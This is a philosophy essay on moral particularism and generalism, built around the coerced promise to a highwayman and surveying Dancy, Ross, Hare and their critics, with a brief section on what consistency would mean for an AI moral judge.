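# Moral particularism and the demand that moral judgments be systematic

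## What particularists and generalists disagree about, and what consistency means

Moral particularism is the view that moral thought and judgment do not depend on moral principles. Generalists, by contrast, think people need moral principles to explain moral truths, to know them, or to act well. Both views come in several versions. Jonathan Dancy, particularism's best-known defender, says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that the boldest version holds that there are no defensible moral principles. He suspects that a more cautious version is easier to defend. On this version, there may be some principles, but moral thought would be just as rational without them, and a perfect moral judge would need far more than principles and the skill to apply them. Väyrynen (2011), in *Moral Particularism*, also lists a sceptical version, on which nobody has good evidence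 that true moral principles exist.

In an old example, a robber stops a traveller on the road and threatens to kill him. The traveller has no money with him, and saves his life by promising to send fifty pounds the following week. The robber lets him go and leaves the country for good. (Eric Chwang, writing on coerced promises, insists on a detail like this. If the robber could still come back and carry out the threat, the traveller would just be paying to avoid being killed.) Does the traveller have any reason to pay?

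In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith took up what he already considered a worn-out question, whether a promise extorted by a highwayman is binding. Cicero, Pufendorf and Hutcheson thought such a promise deserves no regard, while Augustine thought it binding. Smith took a position in between. He thought a gentleman who promised a highwayman five pounds and then kept the money would incur some blame, but that everybody would find it absurd to throw away a hundred thousand pounds to keep one's word to a thief. He concluded that the promise deserves some regard, but that no general rule fixes how much. That depends on the people, their circumstances, the solemnity of the promise, and even how politely the highwayman behaved. Philosophers still disagree. In *Promising Under Duress*, Saprai (2019) says the dominant view is that a coerced promise gives the victim no new reasons,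 and reports a partial dissent from Seana Shiffrin, who thinks it can if the victim offered the promise and the robber did not dictate it.

A judge might treat all promises alike. "Judge" here means anyone, or anything, that gives moral verdicts, not just a court. Smith thought the legal question easy, since no court should make the traveller pay. For this judge, a promise always counts in favour of doing what one promised, whether it was made to a robber or to a friend expecting company at lunch. Is this judge better or worse than one who gives the traveller's promise no weight because it was made at knifepoint?

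### Moral facts and accuracy

If "better" means more accurate, there must be something to be accurate about, and moral realists think there is. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), gives the core of the position as two claims: moral judgments purport to report facts, and at least some of them are true. Some accounts add that the facts hold independently of what anyone thinks. The question about judges needs this addition, because if "the traveller owes nothing" were true simply because the judge thought so, the judge could never get it wrong. Moral realism here is therefore the view that some moral judgments are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. A judge's accuracy is then the degree to which the judge's verdicts match the moral facts, if there are any.

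Moral realism does not settle the dispute between particularists and generalists. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) mentions David McNaughton, who defended a form of realism and argued that it supports particularism. G. E. Moore was also a realist, but he was a utilitarian with a single ruling principle. R. M. Hare thought that moral judgments prescribe conduct rather than describe facts, yet he was a firm generalist. As Väyrynen puts it, the dispute concerns the structure of morality more than its content or foundations.

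### What a moral principle is

Particularists don't object to rules of thumb. "Harming people has generally turned out to be wrong" summarizes past cases and can be useful to anyone. On Väyrynen's account, a principle in the disputed sense must also apply to cases that have not happened, so that one can infer from "it is wrong to harm others" that harming this person tomorrow would be wrong. It must also explain why an act is wrong by identifying the features that make it wrong and leaving out the rest.

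Moral principles can be absolute or contributory. If "it is wrong to break a promise" is an absolute principle, it means that every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall. As a contributory principle, it means only that promise-breaking always counts against an act, which may still be right because of its other features. A consideration that counts for or against an act without settling whether the act is right overall is a contributory reason (many philosophers write "pro tanto reason"). If one absolute principle holds that all acts of one type are wrong, and another that all acts of a second type are right, a single act of both types shows that one of the principles is false. Two contributory principles can both be true even when one counts for an act and the other counts against it. However, as Dancy notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributory principles do not settle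 how the contributions add up.

A judge can therefore be wrong about the overall verdict or about the reasons for it. Suppose two judges both tell the traveller to keep his money. One thinks the promise counted for something but was outweighed, while the other thinks it never counted. They agree on the verdict, but at most one of them is right about the reasons. The difference matters because an outweighed reason may still leave grounds for regret or a duty to make amends. It may also outweigh the other considerations in a different case, such as when the sum is five pounds and nobody else needs the money.

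A second distinction is between standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, and guides, which help people decide what to do. Ridge and McKeever, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrate it with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" may explain what success consists in, but it doesn't help someone decide what to buy. "Have a diversified portfolio" is better advice. Utilitarians have often held that maximizing happiness is what makes an act right, but that ordinary people should mostly follow common-sense rules when making decisions. Kant seems to have meant the categorical imperative to be both a standard and a guide. Applying a guide can still require judgment. Väyrynen cites H. L. A. Hart's example of the rule "No vehicles in the park", which leaves someone to decide whether a Jeep mounted as a war memorial is a vehicle.

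The judge who treats all promises alike is using "a promise always counts" as a guide. This doesn't show that the principle is also true as a standard. A particularist could think it false as a standard and still concede that some people would do well to follow it.

### Where the dispute came from

Particularists often trace their view to Aristotle. In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he warns that claims about noble and just conduct hold only for the most part. He says that even good things do harm in many cases, since wealth has destroyed some people and courage others. He adds that an educated person looks for only as much precision as the subject allows. Scholars still argue about whether this makes him a particularist.

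The modern history starts around 1930. A. C. Ewing argued in 1929 that only two principled pictures of morality were plausible, one judging acts by their consequences and the other by duties that do not reduce to consequences, and that neither was adequate. A year later, Ross (1930) listed what he called prima facie duties in *The Right and the Good*. These were to keep promises and tell the truth, to repair wrongs one has done, to return services, to see that people get what they merit, to benefit others, to improve oneself, and not to injure anyone. Each of these always counts, but when they conflict, Ross thought, one can only study the situation until one forms a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing. He answered the complaint that his list was unsystematic by saying that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic". Ross is therefore a generalist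 about contributory reasons and close to a particularist about overall verdicts. He also took it as self-evident that to make a promise is to create a moral claim on oneself. If that holds without exception, the traveller's promise counts too, though his duties to his family may outweigh it. Smith had reached much the same position by appealing to common opinion, holding that such a promise always has some weight but that no rule determines how much.

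Hare, writing in the 1950s and 1960s, wanted more order than this. His central idea, taken from Kant, was universalizability, which requires anyone who judges an act wrong to make the same judgment of any other act that is like it in the relevant respects. From this he argued for a form of consequentialism. Dancy described the conclusions of his own book *Moral Reasons* (1993) as the "mirror image" of Hare's. He objected to an assumption he found in both Hare and Ross, that a consideration that counts for or against an act in one case counts the same way wherever it occurs. Dancy called this atomism and opposed it with holism, the claim that a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. McNaughton and Piers Rawling have questioned whether Hare ever held the atomist view. They have a point, at least in that judging similar acts alike is different from counting each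 feature the same way everywhere. Using the word "consistency" for both causes a good deal of confusion.

### Five things people call consistency

In the weakest, purely logical sense, a judge is consistent if all her beliefs can be true together. A judge who thinks that the traveller has some reason to pay and also that he has none is inconsistent in this sense. But she can consistently think that a promise to a friend gives a reason and that the traveller's promise gives none. Her beliefs would contradict each other only if she also believed that every promise gives a reason, which is the kind of contributory principle that a particularist does without. Dancy observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that logical consistency is all we require of reasons for belief, and that insisting on more in ethics begs the question.

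A second sense of consistency comes from supervenience, the thesis that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect. Tristram McPherson's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*, is a bank manager who embezzles a client's money. If another act matched this one exactly, including the sum, the method, the client's trust, what the manager did with the money and everything that followed, it seems that act could not be right. In 1988 James Klagge turned the thesis into a rule for people making moral judgments. An earlier version of *Supervenience in Ethics* gives his rule, which is that anyone who treats two circumstances as morally different, while believing them identical in all the underlying respects, makes a mistake.

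Particularists can sign up to that. If two travellers made the same promise to the same sort of robber and everything else matched as well, then both have a reason to pay or neither does. But the traveller and the man with a lunch appointment do not match, because only one of them had a knife at his throat, and supervenience leaves open whether the knife matters. Nor does it supply a principle as it stands. Väyrynen points out that a description full enough to guarantee the same verdict would include a mass of irrelevant detail, such as whether the act took place east of Hollywood. (Some generalists try to get from supervenience to principles by a longer route.)

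Most pairs of cases a judge meets are similar but not identical, which leaves some room for dispute. According to Dancy, everyone agrees that if the verdicts differ, the cases must differ in some relevant way. A generalist might require the judge to give a principle that separates them. A particularist might be satisfied with a reason ("he was in fear of his life"), and some particularists would not require the judge to give even that, so long as a difference exists.

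A case and the same case retold are alike in every respect. Suppose someone describes the traveller's position to a judge on Monday, and again on Thursday with the sentences in another order and "highwayman" in place of "robber". The judge finds some reason to pay on Monday and none on Thursday, having learned nothing in between. If there are moral facts, one of those two verdicts is false. The judge lacks stability, which is the quality of giving the same verdict when the same case is retold. Particularism doesn't excuse this lack, since a particularist wants the judge to respond to the features of the case, and the order of the sentences is not one of them. Stability is a modest virtue, however, because a judge could give the same wrong answer every time. A retelling that adds a new fact, such as that the robber was courteous, changes the case, and on Smith's view it might properly change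 the answer.

The two sides stop agreeing when consistency is taken to mean treating a feature as the same reason wherever it occurs. Some critics of particularism think that consistent thinking in ethics is exactly this. A judge who counts a promise to a friend as a reason to turn up for lunch must then count the traveller's promise as a reason to pay. The judge may still tell the traveller to keep his money, because other reasons can outweigh the promise, but may not give the promise a weight of zero. A particularist thinks that zero can be the correct weight, and that a judge who cannot assign it will misread some cases. Generalists can also let the traveller off completely, by saying that the feature which gives the reason is "a promise freely given", which the traveller's promise was not. Treating all promises alike is therefore only one way of judging uniformly, and a rather crude one.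 One of the main disputes between the two sides is how far repairs of this sort can go.

Finally, people call a judge consistent if she is systematic, meaning that she derives her verdicts from a few principles and applies those principles the same way in every case. A judge can have uniform reasons without being systematic. Ross, for example, counts each of his duties the same way everywhere but has no principle from which the overall verdict follows. A judge can also be systematic when the same fact is a reason in some cases and not in others. On a reading of Kant that Ridge and McKeever report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness is compatible with the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing.

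Even a convinced generalist should not conclude that a moral judgment is accurate just because it follows from principles. Someone who lies to strangers but never to friends is inconsistent if their principle is "don't lie". Dancy notes that the same person becomes consistent by switching to "don't lie to your friends", without lying any less.

### Why this matters for an artificial judge

People who favour giving moral or quasi-legal decisions to AI systems often present uniformity as an advantage, because one system can decide every case without getting tired or favouring friends. They are partly praising stability, which particularists have as much reason to want as generalists do. If a panel of human judges excuses one traveller and blames another whose case is the same in every detail, at least one of those judgments is mistaken.

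A developer might build a system to give promises the same kind of weight everywhere, or to work from a short list of written principles. If the principles are true and complete enough, the system should get more cases right. But if Dancy is right that a promise sometimes counts for nothing, a system that always gives promises the same kind of weight will get every such case wrong.

The same ambiguity affects how one would test such a judge. A system that gives different answers to the traveller's case when it is worded in ten different ways is at fault on any view. But a test that compares the traveller's case with the lunch appointment, and marks the system down for giving weight to only one of the two promises, assumes generalism.

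## The particularist case: a reason in one situation may not be a reason in another

Dancy's argument that a promise can be a reason in one case and not in another starts outside ethics, with reasons for belief. If something looks red to a woman, that normally gives her a reason to believe it is red. But suppose she believes that a drug she took earlier makes blue things look red to her and red things look blue. The same appearance is now a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy insists, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the appearance is then no reason at all to believe the thing is red, rather than a weak reason outweighed by what she knows about the drug.

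Ordinary reasons for action seem to vary in the same way. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but when the law interferes in private life, illegality can be a reason to do the act as a protest. In *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, McNaughton and Rawling describe a winter visit to Moscow. The cold is a reason to wear a coat, but for a visitor who wants to impress his hosts with his endurance, it is also a reason to leave the coat off.

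Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, and that is normally a reason to do it. If the man is sweating because he is torturing somebody, wiping his brow may still be considerate, but Dancy thinks that is no reason to do it. A seminar handout, Harvard University's *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), collects more of his examples, mostly from *Moral Reasons*. Someone who has borrowed a book normally has a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. The pleasure an act brings is normally a reason for it, but when Little Joe squishes worms for fun, his pleasure counts against what he is doing. Even if every right action pains Satan, his pain is no reason to stop acting rightly. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy says a promise made under duress gives no reason at all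 to keep it, which would settle the traveller's case.

This is the holism that Dancy set against atomism. As Berker spells it out in *Particular Reasons* (2007), if any feature of an act that can be described without moral terms, such as that it would break a promise, gives a reason for or against the act in one possible situation, there is another possible situation in which it gives the opposite reason or none. A feature could count the same way in every actual case and still fit this claim. But the claim covers every such feature, so no list of examples can establish it. Someone can agree about the worms and the stolen book and still think, as *Ethics without reasons?* suggests, that an animal's suffering always counts against causing it. Garrett Cullity, in his part of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), defends a mixed view on which some reasons vary and others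 don't. Berker reports that Dancy himself allowed for a "privileged few" reasons that don't vary, probably including the deliberate infliction of undeserved pain.

### Why moral reasons should be like the others

According to the Harvard University handout, Dancy has relied less on these examples since about 2000 and more on an argument from reasons in general. Reasons for belief vary with the context, as do ordinary reasons for action and reasons in art, where a metaphor that is telling in one place is trite in another. If all of these vary, it would be very strange if moral reasons didn't. The generalist would have to say that people reason in one way about colours and coats and in a quite different way about right and wrong. Dancy adds that nobody can say with any confidence which reasons are the moral ones. Someone on her way to meet a friend for lunch has promised to be there and also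 likes the friend's company. If she can't tell where her moral reasons stop and the others start, it is hard to believe that the two kinds work differently.

The argument shifts the burden of proof onto the generalist but doesn't prove that moral reasons vary. Its premises are also less secure than Dancy suggests. The handout lists ways to deny holism about reasons for belief, which he says nobody ever thought of doing. An epistemologist might say that the object's looking red is still evidence that it is red, but that what the woman knows about the drug outweighs it. This is hard to accept, because a woman who had taken the drug and still thought that looking red was some evidence of being red wouldn't have understood what the drug does. Others would say that how things seem was never the basic reason. It also isn't obvious how to build a similar case for whatever gives people reason to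 believe that 1 + 2 = 3.

### Favourers, enablers and disablers

If a promise counts in one case and not in another, something must explain the difference. Dancy argues that facts can bear on what someone should do without being reasons for or against it. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch. Dancy calls the fact that she promised a favourer, meaning a reason in favour of going. The fact that nobody forced her to promise is an enabler, a background condition without which the promise would give her no reason to go. Dancy doesn't count it as a further reason. If the friend had held a knife to her throat until she promised, the threat would be a disabler, and the promise would give her no reason to go.

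Other facts change how much a reason counts. If she gave her word solemnly, that may be an intensifier, which makes the promise weigh more. If she agreed in passing, months ago, that may be an attenuator, which makes it weigh less. Neither fact is itself a reason to go or to stay at home. One can add more roles, and the handout proposes disablers of enablers, intensifiers of intensifiers, and "flippers", which turn a reason for something into a reason against it. The drug in the colour example would be a flipper.

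Generalists can reply here too that the real reason is a promise freely given. Dancy thinks this repair has no natural end, because one must also add that she did not promise to do something immoral, and then whatever the next counterexample requires. Even a complete list, he says, would guarantee that there is a reason somewhere in it, but the promise would still be the part that favours the act. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, write as generalists but accept this point for the simplest enabler, the ability to act. They agree that the reason to turn up for lunch is that one promised, and that being able to get there is not part of that reason.

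Joseph Raz disagrees, in an argument that Cullity reports and rejects. Raz argues that a reason for an act just is what counts in its favour, so nothing could be relevant to evaluating the act and yet be no part of the reasons. The handout also suggests that the list of conditions would not be long, since it is difficult to think of more than three or four for any of Dancy's cases. That seems right about promises. The outcome of this argument matters a good deal because, as McNaughton and Rawling point out, the more one includes in a reason, the harder it is to find a case in which it counts differently.

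Removing the opposing reasons helps distinguish a disabled reason from an outweighed one. Suppose nothing counts against paying the robber, because the traveller is rich, the sum is tiny, and the payment will encourage nobody to rob again. On Smith's view, which gives the promise some weight, the traveller now ought to pay. On Dancy's view he still has no reason to, because the knife disabled the promise. But a holist can't treat this thought experiment as proof, since changing the circumstances might itself change how much the promise counts. Some cases are also hard to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a very funny but offensive remark. People may agree that one shouldn't make it and still not know whether its being funny counted slightly in its favour or not at all.

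### The attack on Ross

Ross held that a promise always gives some reason to keep it. Dancy applauds him for recognizing that many features matter, but thinks he was wrong to assume that each matters in the same way every time. He starts with counterexamples. Suppose someone promises not to keep her next three promises, and then promises to have lunch. Her promise to have lunch now seems to be a reason not to go. Dancy says one can also, with a little ingenuity, find a case in which a statement's truth is a reason not to make it. Lying does not always count against an act either, since in some games it is part of the fun.

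The three promises are less damaging to Ross than they look. McNaughton and Rawling point out that one fact can count both for and against the same act. Suppose someone threatens to harm several people who don't deserve it unless a bystander harms one such person. The fact that the bystander's act would cause undeserved harm is then a reason for it, because it would prevent more such harm, and still a reason against it. Ross could likewise say that the woman's promise to go to lunch is a reason to go, because her friend is relying on her, and a reason to stay away, because of what she promised earlier. This reply doesn't work for a coerced promise or the torturer's brow, where Dancy argues that the feature gives no reason at all. In those cases Ross would have to insist that there is a faint reason that many people can't detect.

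Dancy then asks why anyone should expect a feature to count the same way everywhere, and says that nobody has given a real answer. Generalists tend to reply that if a promise to a friend counts and a promise to a robber doesn't, the difference needs explaining. Dancy agrees. The robber's knife explains the difference, but explaining how two cases differ doesn't require a rule that covers every case.

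Ross also has to explain how anyone could know that a promise always counts. He thought people notice that a promise counts in one case and see straight away that it must count in every case. He called this "intuitive induction", to distinguish it from ordinary induction, which would mean checking one promise after another. But it is hard to see what in a single case could reveal this about all the others. Dancy thinks the only available answer relies on an isolation test, on which a feature is relevant in a case if and only if it would decide the issue in any case where it was the only relevant feature. If the woman's promise were all that mattered, she should go to lunch, and if the traveller's promise were all that mattered, he should pay. The promise therefore passes the test in both cases, and on this test any feature that is relevant in one case is relevant in every case.

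Every feature passes a test that asks whether it would decide the issue if it were the only relevant one. If nothing mattered except the colour of a friend's shoelaces, the shoelaces would decide the issue too, because the test already assumes that they matter. Dropping the word "relevant" makes the test worse, since one then has to imagine an act with only one feature, such as an act that is kind and has no other features. The test would also miss features that matter only in combination with others. Dancy's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to betray the other. He says that one prisoner has reasons only if the other does. He finds the test peculiar, like working out what a footballer contributed to today's win by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field.

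The test does fail as a way of getting from one case to all the others. But giving it up may create a serious problem, because Dancy also rejects what he calls the kitchen-scales picture, in which each reason has a fixed weight whatever else is on the scales, and judging means adding up the weights. (A review in the TLS illustrates the difficulty with the example of someone who thinks pain is bad but the pain of murderers is good.) Berker doubts that much is left of the idea of a reason once this picture is rejected too. In Newton's theory of gravity, the pull of one body on another depends only on their masses and positions, and the total force on a body is the sum of the separate pulls. If instead each pull depended on every other body around, and no formula gave the total, knowing that one body pulls another to the left would no longer be enough to work out how the second would move if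 nothing else acted on it, or what would happen if the first went away.

Berker thinks the particularists' notion of "counts in favour" has the same problem. To avoid it, McNaughton and Rawling suggest letting a reason's weight change with the context but still adding up the weights within each context. This keeps the variation that Dancy's examples support. But Berker argues that particularists who accept a formula for combining reasons must also accept exceptionless principles.

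### Pain and shoelaces

If almost any feature can matter in the right context, it is unclear why pain seems so much more important than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Margaret Little, another particularist, has said that given a rich enough story, even shoelace colour or the day of the week can matter morally. In a passage that McNaughton and Rawling quote, Dancy himself worries that holism distinguishes damage to one's health from the number of leaves on a tree only by how often each matters. Critics call this flattening the moral landscape.

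His answer is that some features are default reasons, which "arrive switched on" though circumstances may switch them off. Other features arrive switched off. A default reason needs explaining only when it doesn't count. Nobody needs to be told why a promise to a friend is a reason to turn up. If the traveller's promise gives him no reason to pay, that needs explaining, and the knife explains it. Facts about shoelaces need explaining only when they do count as reasons. A feature may also be a default reason in one direction only. The fact that an act will cause pain counts against it without further explanation, but might count in its favour if the pain is part of an athletic achievement.

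The idea of a default reason is attractive but hard to pin down. McKeever and Ridge observe that every reason needs at least one enabler, since nobody has a reason to do what they can't do, so strictly speaking there are no default reasons. One can set aside the conditions that apply to all reasons and say that a default reason needs no enablers of its own. But then promises aren't default reasons if the absence of duress counts as an enabler, though they can be if duress counts as a disabler. Since both descriptions fit the same facts, McKeever and Ridge conclude that the distinction can't mark a deep difference in the nature of things. They think only a pragmatic version of it survives, and that this may show no more than that pain stands out from shoelaces in the circumstances people actually live in. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, concludes that default reasons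 can't uniquely support particularism anyway.

McNaughton and Rawling think instead that a few reasons hold everywhere, and that causing undeserved harm and breaching fidelity always count against an act. In *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, Tuck (2025) argues that default reasons and all the similar proposals fail, but that particularists can do without them. Tuck reasons that nobody can survey the moral landscape as a whole, and that a person making a decision only has to compare the reasons in front of her to tell which are stronger. That may be enough for making decisions, but it doesn't explain why pain is among the stronger reasons so much more often than shoelaces are.

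### What the good judge knows

Particularists and generalists agree that a good judge is fully sensitive to the reasons in a case, but they differ over what makes her so. Dancy thinks that experience has taught her a range of ways in which a feature can matter. He compares this to knowing the word "and". People think of it as joining two things, but English speakers also say that the smoke rose higher and higher, or ask a child they find downstairs in the middle of the night, "And what do you think you are doing?" They handle these uses without working them out from a central meaning. Dancy thinks that someone who understands cruelty similarly knows the various differences an act's cruelty can make, and can recognize new ones.

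Other cases can help a particularist in a limited way. Suppose a tenant promises to do unpaid work for a landlord who has hinted at eviction. If she remembers the traveller, she may think that pressure mattered there and so could matter here, and look more closely at the landlord's hint. Dancy doesn't object to that, and even allows that she might sometimes need to compare cases to see the right answer. But she may not conclude that the pressure must matter here because it mattered there. Two particularists who disagree about the tenant can argue in the same way, each bringing up simpler cases that clarify this one. They may never agree, but principles don't guarantee agreement either.

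A generalist may take an ordinary remark such as "that's stealing, so you shouldn't do it" to be a short argument with an unstated premise, that stealing is always wrong or always counts against an act. Dancy thinks the speaker is only saying that the act is stealing and is wrong for that reason, without making an argument.

Anyone can see that the robber has a knife, but seeing that the knife cancels the promise takes something more. In *ethics without principles*, an interview with Dancy, Marshall summarizes Dancy's view as the claim that relevance requires judgment beyond observation and inference. John McDowell has nevertheless compared moral judgment to perception, since a person of the right character can look at a situation and see what it calls for. In *Moral Reasons* Dancy described the good person as having a "contentless ability" to discern what matters when it matters. That comes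 close to naming the ability without explaining it, and many who sympathize with particularism want to say more.

### Whether this is rational

Some critics call particularism irrational because it lets the same feature be a reason in one case and not in another. Dancy replies that consistency requires only beliefs that can all be true together. Suppose a woman trusts a red appearance on Monday, then takes a drug that makes blue things look red, and on Tuesday treats a red appearance as a sign of blue. Her beliefs are consistent because Monday's object can be red and Tuesday's blue even though both looked red. Dancy sees no reason to hold moral judgments to a stricter standard.

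This answers the charge of contradiction, but it sets a low standard, since a judge who gave weight to promises purely at whim could meet it too. Critics similarly ask what separates moral choice from picking a rum truffle one day and a peppermint cream the next, if not a duty to choose alike in like cases. Dancy answers that moral choices involve weighty reasons, and choosing chocolates normally doesn't. The whimsical judge's mistake, then, is that she gets the reasons wrong. That is a fair answer, but if a judge can misread every promise she meets without ever contradicting herself, we can't learn much about her accuracy by checking her beliefs for contradictions.

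Particularists often add an argument from Wittgenstein, which Cullity summarizes. On this argument, people can keep applying a concept in the same way even if nobody can state a rule for it in other terms. If so, a judge may apply the word "cruel" consistently even though no one could describe in neutral language what all cruel acts have in common. Her consistency would involve more than avoiding contradiction, but someone who compared only the neutral features of her cases might not be able to detect it.

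### How much particularists deny

Not every particularist would accept the example of the torturer's brow. Cullity ranks particularist positions by strength. On the mildest, which Ross could have accepted, no finite set of descriptive conditions settles whether an act is right overall. On a stronger position, nor does any descriptive feature, such as having promised, always count in the same direction. The strongest extends this to partly evaluative features, such as cruelty, and Cullity finds this version in *Moral Reasons*. He separates the question of whether reasons vary from the question of whether descriptive principles settle verdicts, because philosophers combine answers to the two differently. Roger Crisp and Raz both deny that such principles settle verdicts, but they think that reasons, properly stated, don't vary.

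Richard Holton's version gives principles a larger role. He thinks that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. Another, purely practical version is that people should not rely on principles, whether or not any are true.

In *Ethics Without Principles*, Dancy settled on the more modest claim that moral thought and judgment are possible without a suitable supply of principles. He can accept that a few reasons never vary, since he would say that this is because of their particular content and that being a reason doesn't require it. McNaughton and Rawling, who believe in such reasons, agree with him that nobody needs them for any purpose. Chappell (2005), reviewing the book, objects that Dancy's claim is too easy if taken literally, since it is also possible to type an entire novel with one's elbows. On Chappell's reading, Dancy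 must mean that people of sound moral judgment do quite well without principles. That is a much bigger claim to make about a society in which most people rely on rules such as "keep your promises" and expect others to follow them.

The modest claim does not imply that the judge who gives weight to every promise is mistaken. The judge might not need the principle, but it might still be true. To show that the judge is wrong about the traveller, one has to show that the traveller's promise counts for nothing. Dancy relies on intuitions about the case and on the analogy with other kinds of reasons to argue for this.

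## The generalist case: morality has principles, even if they are hedged

Only some generalists think every promise gives a reason to keep it, so a generalist can agree with Dancy that the traveller's promise counts for nothing. Kant and Mill made the strongest claim, that a single principle settles what anyone ought to do overall. Ross claimed less with his list of duties. Other generalists hold only that some true principles explain why acts are right or wrong, and they allow those principles to have exceptions, much as "ravens are black" is true despite albino ravens.

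Particularism would be refuted if someone established Kant's principle or Mill's. But both are highly controversial, as Väyrynen (2018) remarks in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, and generalists who make a claim only about the structure of morality may not want their case to depend on resolving the dispute between Kantians and utilitarians. Most recent generalists therefore defend a weaker claim.

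### Reasons that never vary

Both sides agree that some reasons vary with context. In an example from McKeever and Ridge's *Principled Ethics* (2006), cited here from the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, someone promises to buy a friend a plaid cap. After the promise, but not before, the fact that a cap is plaid is a reason to buy it, only because buying a plaid cap would keep the promise. McNaughton and Rawling call dependent reasons like this secondary, and contrast them with primary reasons, which hold in every context. Ross thought of his basic duties much as they think of primary reasons. For him, the fact that an act breaks a promise counts against it without depending on any further fact.

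Roger Crisp complains in *Ethics without reasons?* that Dancy's examples involve reasons that aren't ultimate. The stolen library book seems to be one such example. Having borrowed a book may be a reason to return it to the lender only because the lender has a right to it, and a thief has no such right. The ultimate reason, respect for people's property, would then be the same whether or not the lender had stolen the book.

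McKeever and Ridge reject secondary reasons. They argue that the plaid pattern adds no weight to the promise, and that a reason without weight is no reason. Their reviewer answers that a secondary reason might inherit its weight from the primary one without adding to it. People may also notice secondary reasons more easily than primary ones. Someone can see that an act is deceitful without having worked out that it is ultimately wrong because of, say, the undeserved pain it will cause. If so, reasons could seem to vary everywhere in ordinary life while the ultimate ones stayed fixed, though someone would still have to say what the ultimate ones are.

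Crisp's best candidate is the suffering of a being that cannot reason. He finds it hard not to see such suffering as always counting against the act that causes it. Restricting the claim to such beings removes most of the ways pain might stop counting, since a dog can't deserve its pain, agree to it, or prize it as part of an athletic achievement. A vet who sets a dog's broken leg without an anaesthetic may be acting rightly, but the pain still counts against the act, which is why she should use an anaesthetic if she has one. To reject the candidate, a particularist would have to describe a case in which the dog's suffering makes no difference at all or improves matters, which is very hard to do.

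Dancy can concede this point, though, because he allows for a few such reasons. Väyrynen's 2011 survey adds that a particularist can respond to any single principle by saying that generalists need enough principles to cover the whole of morality.

On a view Crisp has also defended, the virtues and vices supply more features that always count for or against an act. Not every lie is dishonest, so lying may not always count against an act, but dishonesty does. An act's being generous, courageous or just is always a reason to do it. Dancy replies that these features vary too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that "almost all the standard thick concepts" do. Thick concepts, such as cruelty, both describe an act and evaluate it. His example for considerateness is that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it.

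A defender of the virtues may answer that wiping the brow isn't truly considerate, because it ignores the victim. That saves the principle but risks making it trivial. If "murder" just means wrongful killing, "murder is wrong" is true but trivial, and particularists don't need to deny it. A principle about considerateness becomes just as trivial if we call an act considerate only when its considerateness counts in its favour.

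According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rebecca Stangl thinks that a virtue can count for or against an act, but that a vice always counts against it. Each virtue has a target, and a vice is only a tendency to miss such targets. Mercy can make a court's sentence worse if it causes the court to miss the target of justice by a wide margin, but cruelty can't make a sentence better, because being cruel already means missing a target. Stangl can therefore agree with Dancy about the torturer's brow and disagree with him about cruelty, which probably matches many people's intuitions.

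Constantine Sandis is a generalist about the virtues and a particularist about reasons, duties and what one ought to do. He argues that "be kind" can hold without exception even though it doesn't follow that one should always act kindly. He thinks this makes it easier to understand how people teach morality. His view is less useful to a judge, who needs a verdict on a particular act.

A feature that fails to count in even one case has to come off a list of prima facie duties like Ross's, and Ross seems to have applied that rule himself. In 1939 he argued that vicious pleasures aren't good in themselves, and apparently concluded that nobody has a prima facie duty to promote their own pleasure. As Väyrynen (2009) notes in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, that conclusion follows only if such a duty can't have exceptions.

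### Principles with exceptions

Players of the board game Diplomacy lie to one another constantly, and the game is no fun if they don't. Some people see nothing wrong with these lies but still believe that lying is wrong, so they evidently don't mean that every lie is wrong. It is hard to say what they do mean without reducing it to "lying is wrong, except when it isn't", which is true but explains nothing.

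Richard Holton would write the principle about lying as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong". "That's it" means that, given the facts of the case, no other moral principle supersedes this one. If a lie would save an innocent person's life, another principle supersedes it, but the principle about lying remains true because the case doesn't meet its condition. Holton still counts himself a particularist, because he thinks no finite set of such principles covers every case. Gomes (2007), in *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, objects that the "that's it" clause involves a vicious circle. One reason to worry is that a person has to know that no other principle supersedes the one about lying before she can apply it, and every other principle carries the same clause.

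Mark Lance and Margaret Little, whose articles include *Defending Moral Particularism*, also count themselves particularists. In their version of the principle, lying is wrong in privileged conditions, which are those that reveal what lying is by nature. Levine explains the idea with fish eggs. Very few of them become fish, but becoming a fish is what a fish egg does unless something intervenes, and someone who didn't know this wouldn't know what a fish egg was. The game Diplomacy departs from the privileged conditions because its players agreed to the lies in circumstances where lying did have its usual force. This version covers more than Holton's clause does, because the principle about lying loses its point when people sit down to play, even though no weightier principle overrides it.

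Tsu (2009) argues in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie* that such principles can't plausibly be true. Väyrynen objects that Lance and Little treat it as a basic fact about pain or lying that certain conditions are privileged, without explaining what makes them so.

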